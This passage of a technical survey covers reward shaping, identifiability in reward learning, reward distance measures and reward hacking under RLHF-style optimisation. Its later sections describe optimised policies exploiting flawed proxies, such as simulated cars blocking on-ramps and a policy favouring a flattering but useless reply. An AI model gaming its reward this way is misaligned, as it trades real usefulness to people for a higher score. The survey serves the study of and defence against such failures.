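None of these methods guarantees policy invariance. If a reward model overrates certain bad answers, a transformation that preserved the optimal policies would still train the model toward those answers.

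### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked language models to write extra rewards as Python code and trained small PPO agents on them, mostly in MiniGrid. They say they do not claim policy invariance, because nothing forces the code to have the form of a potential difference. A reward the agent can collect only once, such as a bonus for picking up a key, avoids endless loops but can still change which route is best. A bonus on every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

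One of the most common failures was "reward flooding", in which the extra rewards accumulate and outweigh the reward for the task. In a small lava task, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without extra rewards and 38.2% of the time with reward code from a single request, though results varied widely between runs. In the smallest version of DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%.

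Wang and colleagues then ran short training tests and sent the results back to the language model so it could correct its code. A warning appears, for example, when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. In a larger DoorKey task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% of the time with the corrected code.

The feedback may explain only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave the language model the same general warnings in its first request, the advantage of the corrections depended on the task and the model. None of six comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Making four attempts and choosing the best was also competitive.

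The diagnosis relies on a measure of success separate from the reward being tested. Simulated running tasks have no simple measure of this kind, and false alarms on these tasks made the corrections worse. Wang and colleagues do not extend their claims to RLHF or to open-ended language-model agents.

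## When do two reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

So far, a designer has mostly written the reward. Many alignment methods instead use reward learning, in which a program infers the reward from what people do or prefer, because nobody can write down everything they want from an AI system. Even with unlimited data of this kind, many reward functions fit equally well, and the learner may end up with any of them. This is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour.

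### What people's choices leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions several common kinds of data fail to distinguish. One kind is comparisons, the basis of RLHF. A person sees two runs and picks the better one. In the usual model, the person picks the second run with probability

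exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)],

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs and β measures how reliable the person is. Only the difference between the returns matters. In the two-square corridor every run starts in s0, so potential-based shaping leaves the differences alone, and no number of such comparisons can show whether the reward behind them included shaping. Comparisons of short fragments that start in different states would show it.

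People who rate a language model usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to one prompt therefore doesn't change how well a reward model fits the data. Like the potential of a prompt, this amount doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations instead. An expert who always goes right in s1 reveals that going right is best, but not by how much. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage). With β = 10, such an expert goes right in s1 about 87% of the time, and a learner can recover the true advantage gap of 0.19 between the two actions from that rate. But the learner has to know β. If it assumed β = 5, it would infer a gap of 0.38 from the same behaviour.

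### Three changes that preserve the ranking

Redistributing reward over next states preserves the ranking of all policies, as do potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. It changes the rewards for individual transitions but keeps the average for each state and action the same. Suppose an action leads to one state 80% of the time and to another 20% of the time. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 1.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. The agent chooses its action but not the next state, so every policy's average return stays the same. Transitions that never happen don't affect the average, so they can have any reward.

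In an environment with fixed transition probabilities, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved this in 2023, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) built on it. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, that the agent sees the full state, and that the discount factor is between 0 and 1. It covers good and bad policies alike, so it assumes nothing about how well anyone behaves.

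Counting dimensions shows why no other changes preserve the ranking of policies. With three states and two actions, a reward function has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers. For each of the six state-action pairs, only the average over the three next states matters, so redistributing reward among next states accounts for 12 of the 18 dimensions. The potential has one value per state, which accounts for three more. The remaining three dimensions, one for each state, describe how much better one action is than the other. A policy's expected return is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to earn it. Policies can vary these discounted counts in exactly three independent directions, so any difference in the remaining three dimensions, apart from overall scale, changes the ranking.

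Put more simply, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when the set of action advantages under one is a positive multiple of the set under the other. The advantages can be computed for any one fixed policy, such as acting at random.

The next table applies this to each kind of data. It leaves out rewards for transitions that never occur, which none of these data can determine.

| Data | Assumed behaviour | What stays undetermined | Is the ranking of policies settled? |
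|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Optimal, using every optimal action | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | No, only the optimal policies |
| Demonstrations | Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Comparisons of full runs | Boltzmann noise | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states | Yes |
| Comparisons of full runs | No mistakes | At least the same shaping, and scaling | Not in general |

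Error-free comparisons are less informative because they give only an order. Someone who prefers run A to run B, and B to C, might or might not prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. This matters because a policy in a random environment often amounts to such a toss.

For the two middle rows, then, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. These results are for finite, fully observable environments and unlimited data, and they require people to behave exactly as the model assumes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely do. A wrong model of the person can produce a reward outside the harmless class, as the learner with the wrong β nearly did. (In that case only the scale was wrong, so the ranking survived.)

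### The same reward in a new environment

Redistribution preserves the ranking only under the transition probabilities used to compute the averages. For example, an agent is in a hall with a red button and a blue button. The red button sends it to room A with probability 0.8 and to room B with probability 0.2, and the blue button reverses these probabilities. Leaving room A earns 1, leaving room B earns 0, and either ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing red is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and pressing blue is worth 0.18.

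Shaping this reward with a potential of 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else gives 0.9 for entering A and 1 − 1 = 0 for leaving it. A learner that stores one number for each state and action, with no record of the next state, has to average the shaped reward over the possible next states. This gives 0.72 for pressing red, 0.18 for pressing blue, and 0 for leaving either room. Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires behind the buttons.

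| Reward function | Red, before | Blue, before | Red, after | Blue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Shaped, depends on the room entered | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Shaped, then averaged before the swap | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

All three reward functions favour the same button before the swap. Afterwards, the averaged one favours the wrong button because it assigns the credit for reaching room A to pressing red. Exact shaping still favours the right one because it depends on the room the agent actually enters.

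The damage can be much worse when the learned reward does depend on the next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that is correct up to redistribution in the old environment can have any average in the new one. Suppose the true reward for pressing red is 0. A learned reward that gives −2 when red leads to room A and 8 when it leads to room B also averages 0 before the swap. After the swap, it averages 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 8 = 6, far more than the agent could earn from either room. The result covers any data computable from the true action values, including demonstrations by optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts.

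This proves only that some rewards that fit the data are bad, and a learner may not pick one of them. If the environment changes only slightly, the rewards must also be extreme to do the same damage. For example, if the red button's chance of leading to A fell only from 0.8 to 0.79, an average reward of 6 for pressing red would require rewards of −120 and 480. If all learned rewards were between −1 and 1, that average could shift by at most 0.02. Limiting the size of rewards therefore helps against small changes, but it helps much less when the new environment allows a transition that never happened in training, such as walking through a new door, because the training data contain no information about its reward.

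In theory, comparisons of full runs are safer than demonstrations when the reward will be used in a new environment. They leave only exact shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined. If the new environment changes the transition probabilities but makes no new transitions possible, every reward that fits the comparisons still ranks the policies correctly.

These results apply to a program that optimises the learned reward from scratch in the new environment. They don't predict what an already trained agent would do there.

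### Learning a reward that transfers

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to solve this problem for rewards learned from demonstrations. They call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered. The button example is adapted from one in their appendix.

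AIRL trains a network called the discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The agent trains on a reward computed from the discriminator's output, so it earns more for steps that look like the expert's. By the end of training, the agent imitates the expert and the discriminator contains a reward function. Without further restrictions, that function converges to the advantage of each action for the expert. This is the extreme case of shaping, with the optimal value function as the potential. The learned reward still favours the expert's original choices if a wall later blocks the expert's route.

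Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split the function into

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g depends only on the current state. The network h can absorb the shaping, and after training they keep only g.

The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the expert maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it must see the full state.

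If g differs from the true reward by shaping, the averaged shaping term must be the same for every action, because neither reward depends on the action. In the hall, the red and blue buttons must therefore lead to the same expected potential, which is possible only if rooms A and B have the same potential. The same reasoning applies along each link between states, so the potential is the same everywhere and g equals the true reward plus a constant.

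When transitions are random, links alone are not enough. If both buttons led to each room half the time, the rooms would be linked, but both buttons would have the same expected potential whatever the rooms' potentials. The expert's choice of button would then not show which room is better. This problem does not arise in Fu, Luo and Levine's proof that AIRL itself recovers the reward, because they assume deterministic transitions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines which environments and training algorithms allow AIRL to recover a disentangled reward.

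They also claim a converse, that a reward disentangled for all transition probabilities can depend only on the state. This is too strong as stated, because adding exact shaping to the true reward preserves the optimal policies everywhere, and the shaped reward depends on the next state. Their proof uses a reward attached to actions, so it does not rule out exact shaping.

The experiments support the restriction to states. In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and optimising that reward after the transition probabilities changed gave an optimal policy. When the reward could also depend on actions, the new policy was only slightly better than acting at random. In a harder test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the new environment disabled and shrank two of its legs. Agents trained on the state-only reward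 learned to crawl on the remaining legs and scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with −59 for an imitation policy copied from the intact ant and 316 for agents trained on the true reward.

The restriction also has a drawback, because a reward that depends only on states can't directly penalise an action, such as one that uses too much energy. In the Half-Cheetah running task, with the environment unchanged, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

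### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A learned reward will rarely match the true one exactly, so researchers want to measure how close it is. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by a thousand creates a large difference but leaves the ranking unchanged, while a tiny reward differs only slightly from its negative, which reverses the ranking.

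Adam Gleave and co-workers proposed a better measure in 2020, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward function with a standard version,

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is the average over states S and S' and actions A drawn independently from fixed distributions. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the average contains the same term with the opposite sign, so shaping disappears. (Jenner and colleagues derive another rule for choosing one representative from all the rewards that differ by shaping.) EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Rescaling doesn't affect a correlation, so scaling disappears too.

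EPIC ignores the transition probabilities, so it can't remove redistribution. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Blake Wulfe and co-workers proposed in 2022, uses the transition probabilities but is also designed to remove only shaping and scaling. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to remove shaping, scaling and redistribution. One version replaces each reward function with its advantages under a fixed policy, divides them by their overall size, and measures the distance between the results. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

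In the button example, the original and averaged rewards have the same advantages before the wires are swapped, so the STARC distance between them is 0. For an agent that presses each button half the time, those advantages are +0.27 for red and −0.27 for blue. After the swap, only the original reward's advantages change sign, which makes the distance 2, the largest possible with the usual Euclidean measure. EPIC gives the same distance before and after the swap.

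STARC also comes with a bound on regret. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward, J₂ its expected return under the learned one, and d the distance between the two rewards. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

Moving from π₁ to π₂ therefore loses at most a fraction U × d of the gap between the best and the worst policy. The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. The worst loss that such a move can cause also has a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs assume finite environments and full observability, but not that either policy is optimal. They show only that U exists, not how large it is. No move can lose more than the whole gap,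 so the bound is informative only if U × d is below 1. Because U depends on the environment, a distance of 0.1 may rule out a large loss in one environment but not in another.

EPIC's bound holds for all transition probabilities at once, but it is proportional to the size of the true reward function. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that a reward function can contain large numbers even when all policies earn almost the same, and then the bound doesn't rule out losing the whole difference between the best and worst policies. They don't regard STARC's dependence on the transitions as a serious limitation, because a program can estimate the distance from samples of the environment where the reward will be applied. This requires access to that environment in advance. Someone who could sample only from the old hall would measure a distance of 0 and get no warning about the wires.

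A small EPIC distance gives some protection in unknown environments, but a large one need not indicate a problem. For example, suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing red and landing in room A, 0.1 for pressing red and landing in room B, and 0 for everything else. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Whatever the wiring, both rank policies by how often they press red, with earlier presses counting for more, as long as red can lead to one of the rooms. The two rewards therefore agree under all transition probabilities, yet no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. In the original hall, pressing red earns an average of 0.82 under the first reward and 0.28 under the second, and these figures are reversed when the wiring is swapped. In each environment, the average under one reward is a positive multiple of the average under the other, but the multiple differs between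 environments. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that pairs of this kind can have an EPIC distance above 0. This is compatible with Ng and colleagues' converse, which concerns an addition that must be safe for every original reward. A full description of which rewards agree under all transition probabilities still seems to be missing.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret from optimising one reward in place of the other.

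| Distance | Changes it ignores | Needs the transitions | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scaling | No | 0.778 |
| DARD | Shaping, scaling | Yes | 0.782 |
| STARC | Shaping, scaling, redistribution | Yes | 0.856 |

STARC showed a clear but modest advantage in environments small enough for exact calculation. STARC distances were also estimated from samples in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct value is 0. For a reward and its negative, the estimate was 1.71, when the correct value is 2. The estimates still ranked five hand-written rewards correctly, so they can help to choose between candidates, but they are far too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

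### Tasks that no reward can express

For some tasks, no reward function captures what people want, although every result above assumes that one does. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and may turn left at both or right at both, but must not mix the two. If a reward makes both permitted policies optimal, then left and right are each optimal at each junction, so turning left and then right is also optimal. In 2021, David Abel and co-workers showed that such tasks exist even in small, finite environments with full observability and known transitions. They also gave efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. The junction example is easy to fix by including the direction of the first turn in the state, so that a reward can penalise a different second turn.

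An instruction to press a button only finitely many times is harder to repair. With discounting and bounded rewards, the return from pressing it for the first n steps and then stopping approaches the return from pressing it forever as n grows. So if every finite number of presses were optimal, pressing forever would be too. Skalse and Abate found similar limits for many tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or what the agent could do rather than what it does.

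Michael Bowling and co-workers (2023) asked which preferences a reward can express. They start from the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. Preferences must cover every pair of options, be transitive, and have no sudden jumps as probabilities change. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. The paper adds a fifth axiom about time, which says that putting the same first step before two futures must only scale the difference between them by the discount factor. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward function represents them. The result concerns only preferences, so it doesn't assume that transitions are known or that behaviour is optimal.

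The rule about the two junctions violates the axiom about time, because the first turn determines which second turn is better. Suppose someone wants an agent to toss a fair coin to decide which of two patients gets the only available bed, and would object if it picked either patient without tossing. This preference violates independence. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to give the bed to the same patient every time.

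## Is it safe to optimise a reward function that is only nearly right?

If two reward functions rank all policies the same way, a program can safely optimise either one. Rewards that people write by hand or learn from data seldom match what people want so exactly. The true reward captures what people want, and the proxy is the imperfect reward used in its place during training. A good proxy may misrank only a few policies, but optimising it can still be unsafe if training leads to one of them.

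### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

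A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room. Any change that raises the proxy return adds at least one of those two rooms and loses at most the kitchen, so the true return cannot fall. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, the proxy return rises to 0.5 and the true return falls to 0.5.

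Skalse and colleagues proved that in a finite environment where the agent may follow any stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only in two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

The proof is geometric. It represents each policy as a point, given by the discounted counts of how often the policy earns each reward, and each reward function as the direction in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, moving in some third direction raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so a small move in that direction is always possible from a policy in the interior. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't remove the problem, because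 those sets contain solid regions too.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, consists of separate points, so the proxy's direction can differ slightly from the true one without reversing the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy of this kind if at least two policies in the set behave differently. They rotate the true reward's direction until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The definition allows such ties, but few may be possible. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and reward functions can produce only 12 of their 24 possible orderings. In each of those 12, only one pair can tie without making the reward trivial.

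The theorem about stochastic policies doesn't strictly cover a large neural network. A network has far fewer parameters than there are action probabilities, so the policies it can represent form a lower-dimensional surface instead of a solid region. But a similar argument works for the parameters themselves. If the gradients of the true and proxy returns point in different directions at even one setting of the parameters, a small change from that setting can raise the proxy return and lower the true one. An unhackable proxy would need its gradient to align with the true gradient at every setting, which is unlikely for an imperfect reward.

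Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, but Skalse and colleagues write that this is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which a program optimising the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they say an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

### Low training error and high regret

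Developers usually test a learned reward on data that resembles its training data. Lukas Fluri and co-workers describe the problem with this in the title of their 2025 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. A case with three actions shows how low training error can accompany high regret.

Suppose a program chooses one of three replies to a customer. Reply A solves the customer's problem, B is useless, and C is useless but flattering. The reward model learned from replies by an existing program, the base policy, which rarely gave reply C.

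| Reply | Share under the base policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99% of replies, and its average error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. But the best policy under it always gives reply C, which has a true return of 0, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. If the base policy gave reply C only once in 10,000 replies, the average error would fall to 0.0002 and the regret would still be 1.

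A reward error that is small for every action does limit regret. In a one-step task, if no reward is wrong by more than ε, the best policy under the learned reward loses at most 2ε. But training measures the average error, to which an action with probability p contributes only p times its own error. To be sure of losing at most 0.1 here, the developers would need an average error below 0.0005. For a language model, p can be smaller than one in a billion for a readable answer, so no realistic training error gives a useful limit on regret.

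A KL penalty for moving away from the base policy delays the problem in this example. As in RLHF, the best policy under a penalty with coefficient β reweights each base probability by exp(reward/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

| β | Share of reply C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
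| 0.2 | 75% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces B with A, and the true return rises. It peaks at 0.78 when β is about 0.51, then falls as C takes over. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the base model produces the over-rated answer 2% of the time and the learned reward still correlates with quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general pattern, that stronger optimisation makes an unwanted trait more common if the trait is over-represented among the base model's high-reward answers.

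### Stopping before the true return falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues work out when to stop optimising a proxy reward. They measure the proxy's quality by the angle between it and the true reward, after removing differences that don't affect how policies are ranked. This angle is a version of the STARC distance.

Their rule needs only an upper limit θ on this angle. Suppose the next training step moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward may lie up to θ further away, so its angle to the step is at most φ + θ. If the total is no more than 90°, the step can't lower the true return. If it is more, some true reward within the limit would fall, and training should stop. In terms of returns, the program stops when

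(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward),

where the distance is between the visit counts of the old and new policies. Near the start, training can move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later some probabilities reach 0 and can't fall further, so the path has to bend and φ grows.

The rule can stop a program well short of the highest true return. Suppose the learned reward for reply C is 0.8 instead of 2, which puts it at 49° to the true reward. A program that starts by giving each reply a third of the time and follows the steepest path first eliminates B, reaching 56% A and 44% C. It can then increase the proxy return only by replacing C with A. This step is at 79° to the proxy, so the program stops with a true return of 0.56, although continuing would have raised it to 1. The proxy and the 49° angle are not enough to establish that continuing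 is safe, because a true reward of 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C would also be within 49° of the proxy, and under that reward, continuing would lower the return from 0.89 to 0.8.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They took pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised more strongly. The rule prevented the fall every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

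A proxy can be hackable without causing harm when it is optimised. Almost all the mixed proxies ranked some policies wrongly and were therefore hackable, but the true return fell at some point in only 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how the experimenters drew their rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real proxies.

To apply the rule, a developer needs θ and the visit counts of successive policies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate of θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. Visit counts are easy to compute in a small grid, but estimating them in a large environment takes many sample runs and gives noisy results.

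Language models pose a further difficulty because the angle gives every possible action equal weight, however rarely a policy takes it. In the original example, where reply C had a learned reward of 2, the angle between the two rewards is 90° even though they agree on 99% of the base policy's replies. Nearly all possible token strings are gibberish, so the angle between two rewards for text would mostly depend on how they score gibberish. A reward model can be accurate on readable text while its angle from the true reward is still too large for the rule to permit useful training.

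### Staying close to the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a sensible base policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

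One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

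Their theorem limits how much such a policy can lose. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Measure each gain over the base policy as an average per step, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The theorem requires the new policy to visit only pairs that the base policy also visits, because otherwise the ratio would be infinite.

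In the example of the three replies, r is 0.92. A policy that always gives reply A has a χ² of 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and the theorem guarantees that its true return is at least 0.29 higher than the base policy's. The actual gain is 0.5. A policy that always gives reply C has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.51. The actual loss is 0.5.

The theorem suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). In the example, λ is about 0.2, and the policy that maximises this objective gives reply A 92% of the time and reply C 8% of the time. Its true return is 0.92, while no choice of β gives more than 0.78 with the KL penalty. The χ² penalty discourages the rare reply much more strongly because χ² grows with the visit ratio, whereas the KL penalty grows only with the ratio's logarithm. *Robust Optimization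 for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a penalty should compare a policy with the base policy by the states it reaches as well as the actions it chooses in each state. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee like theirs. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

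The next table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
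| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments, and the χ² penalty prevented it in all five. Its advantage over the KL penalty was large for glucose control and very small for RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths for each method and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to trust the formula for λ.

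The formula requires r, which a developer could estimate by asking experts to rate a sample of the base policy's outputs. This estimate can again miss rare errors. In a sample of 100 replies, there is a 37% chance that reply C never appears. The estimated correlation is then 1, so λ is 0 and there is no penalty. A larger sample solves the problem for an error that occurs once in 100 replies, but not for one that occurs once in a billion.

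The divergence is also hard to keep small. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more probable than under the base model, the whole answer becomes about 145 times more probable, and if this is typical, χ² is about 144. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy return then has to rise by more than 5.2 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. The penalty is the same whether the answers that become more probable are good or bad. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it has a χ² of about a million.

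In environments with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the visit ratios using a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The theorem holds for the exact divergence, so an error in this estimate can invalidate the guarantee.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. It proves that if the base model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, some policies get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies have barely higher true quality than the base model.

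Suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers once in a hundred times adds at least 10 to its average reward, and its KL divergence is only about 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10, but its KL divergence is about 0.0003. The χ² divergence rises from about 100,000 for the first policy to about 100 million for the second, so Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty would rule out both.

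Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. The factor exp(reward/β) splits into exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β). Because error and quality are independent, the error factor has the same average at every level of quality, so quality rises exactly as it would if the program optimised the true reward.

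Independence is a demanding condition. In the example of the three replies, the errors are small and bounded, but they all fall on a bad reply, and optimisation ruins the policy anyway. Kwa and colleagues give another case, in which quality follows a normal distribution and only answers within one standard deviation of the average have any error, which is also normal. Selecting for ever higher reward then favours middling answers with lucky errors. (They state that the average quality returns to 0. It should approach 1, the top of the middling range, but either way it stops improving.)

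Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by having Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The KL divergence would have been 13.35, because the chat model was so unlikely to write that sequence. But 16,000 samples are too few to measure events that occur once in a billion, and the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A developer would also need to know the tail of the error, which requires knowing the true quality of extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward and argue that the error's tail is probably similar.

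Even with heavy tails, training might not find the policies in the proof. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples. The danger is greater if milder forms of the same flaw are common, because training can then reach the extreme form gradually. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence than converge on the policies in the proof. They worry more about programs that adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target.

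Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. Reward models in RLHF usually give unbounded scores, but a transformation such as PAR's sigmoid limits them to between 0 and 1. Bounding isn't always appropriate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward has extreme values. If profits and losses are clipped, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

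### Over-optimisation in experiments

The hackability results and the heavy-tail theorem show that bad policies exist, but only experiments can show how often training produces them. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and co-workers built flawed proxies for several environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

In the standard experiment on language models, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained small reward models on the judgements of a larger "gold" model, optimised answers against the small models, and used the gold model to measure true quality. The gap between the two scores grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. Karwowski and colleagues note that the decline in true quality was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they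 attribute the decline to a dependence between error and quality. Their positive theorem assumes that the two are independent.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality can start to fall before training has finished one pass through the data.

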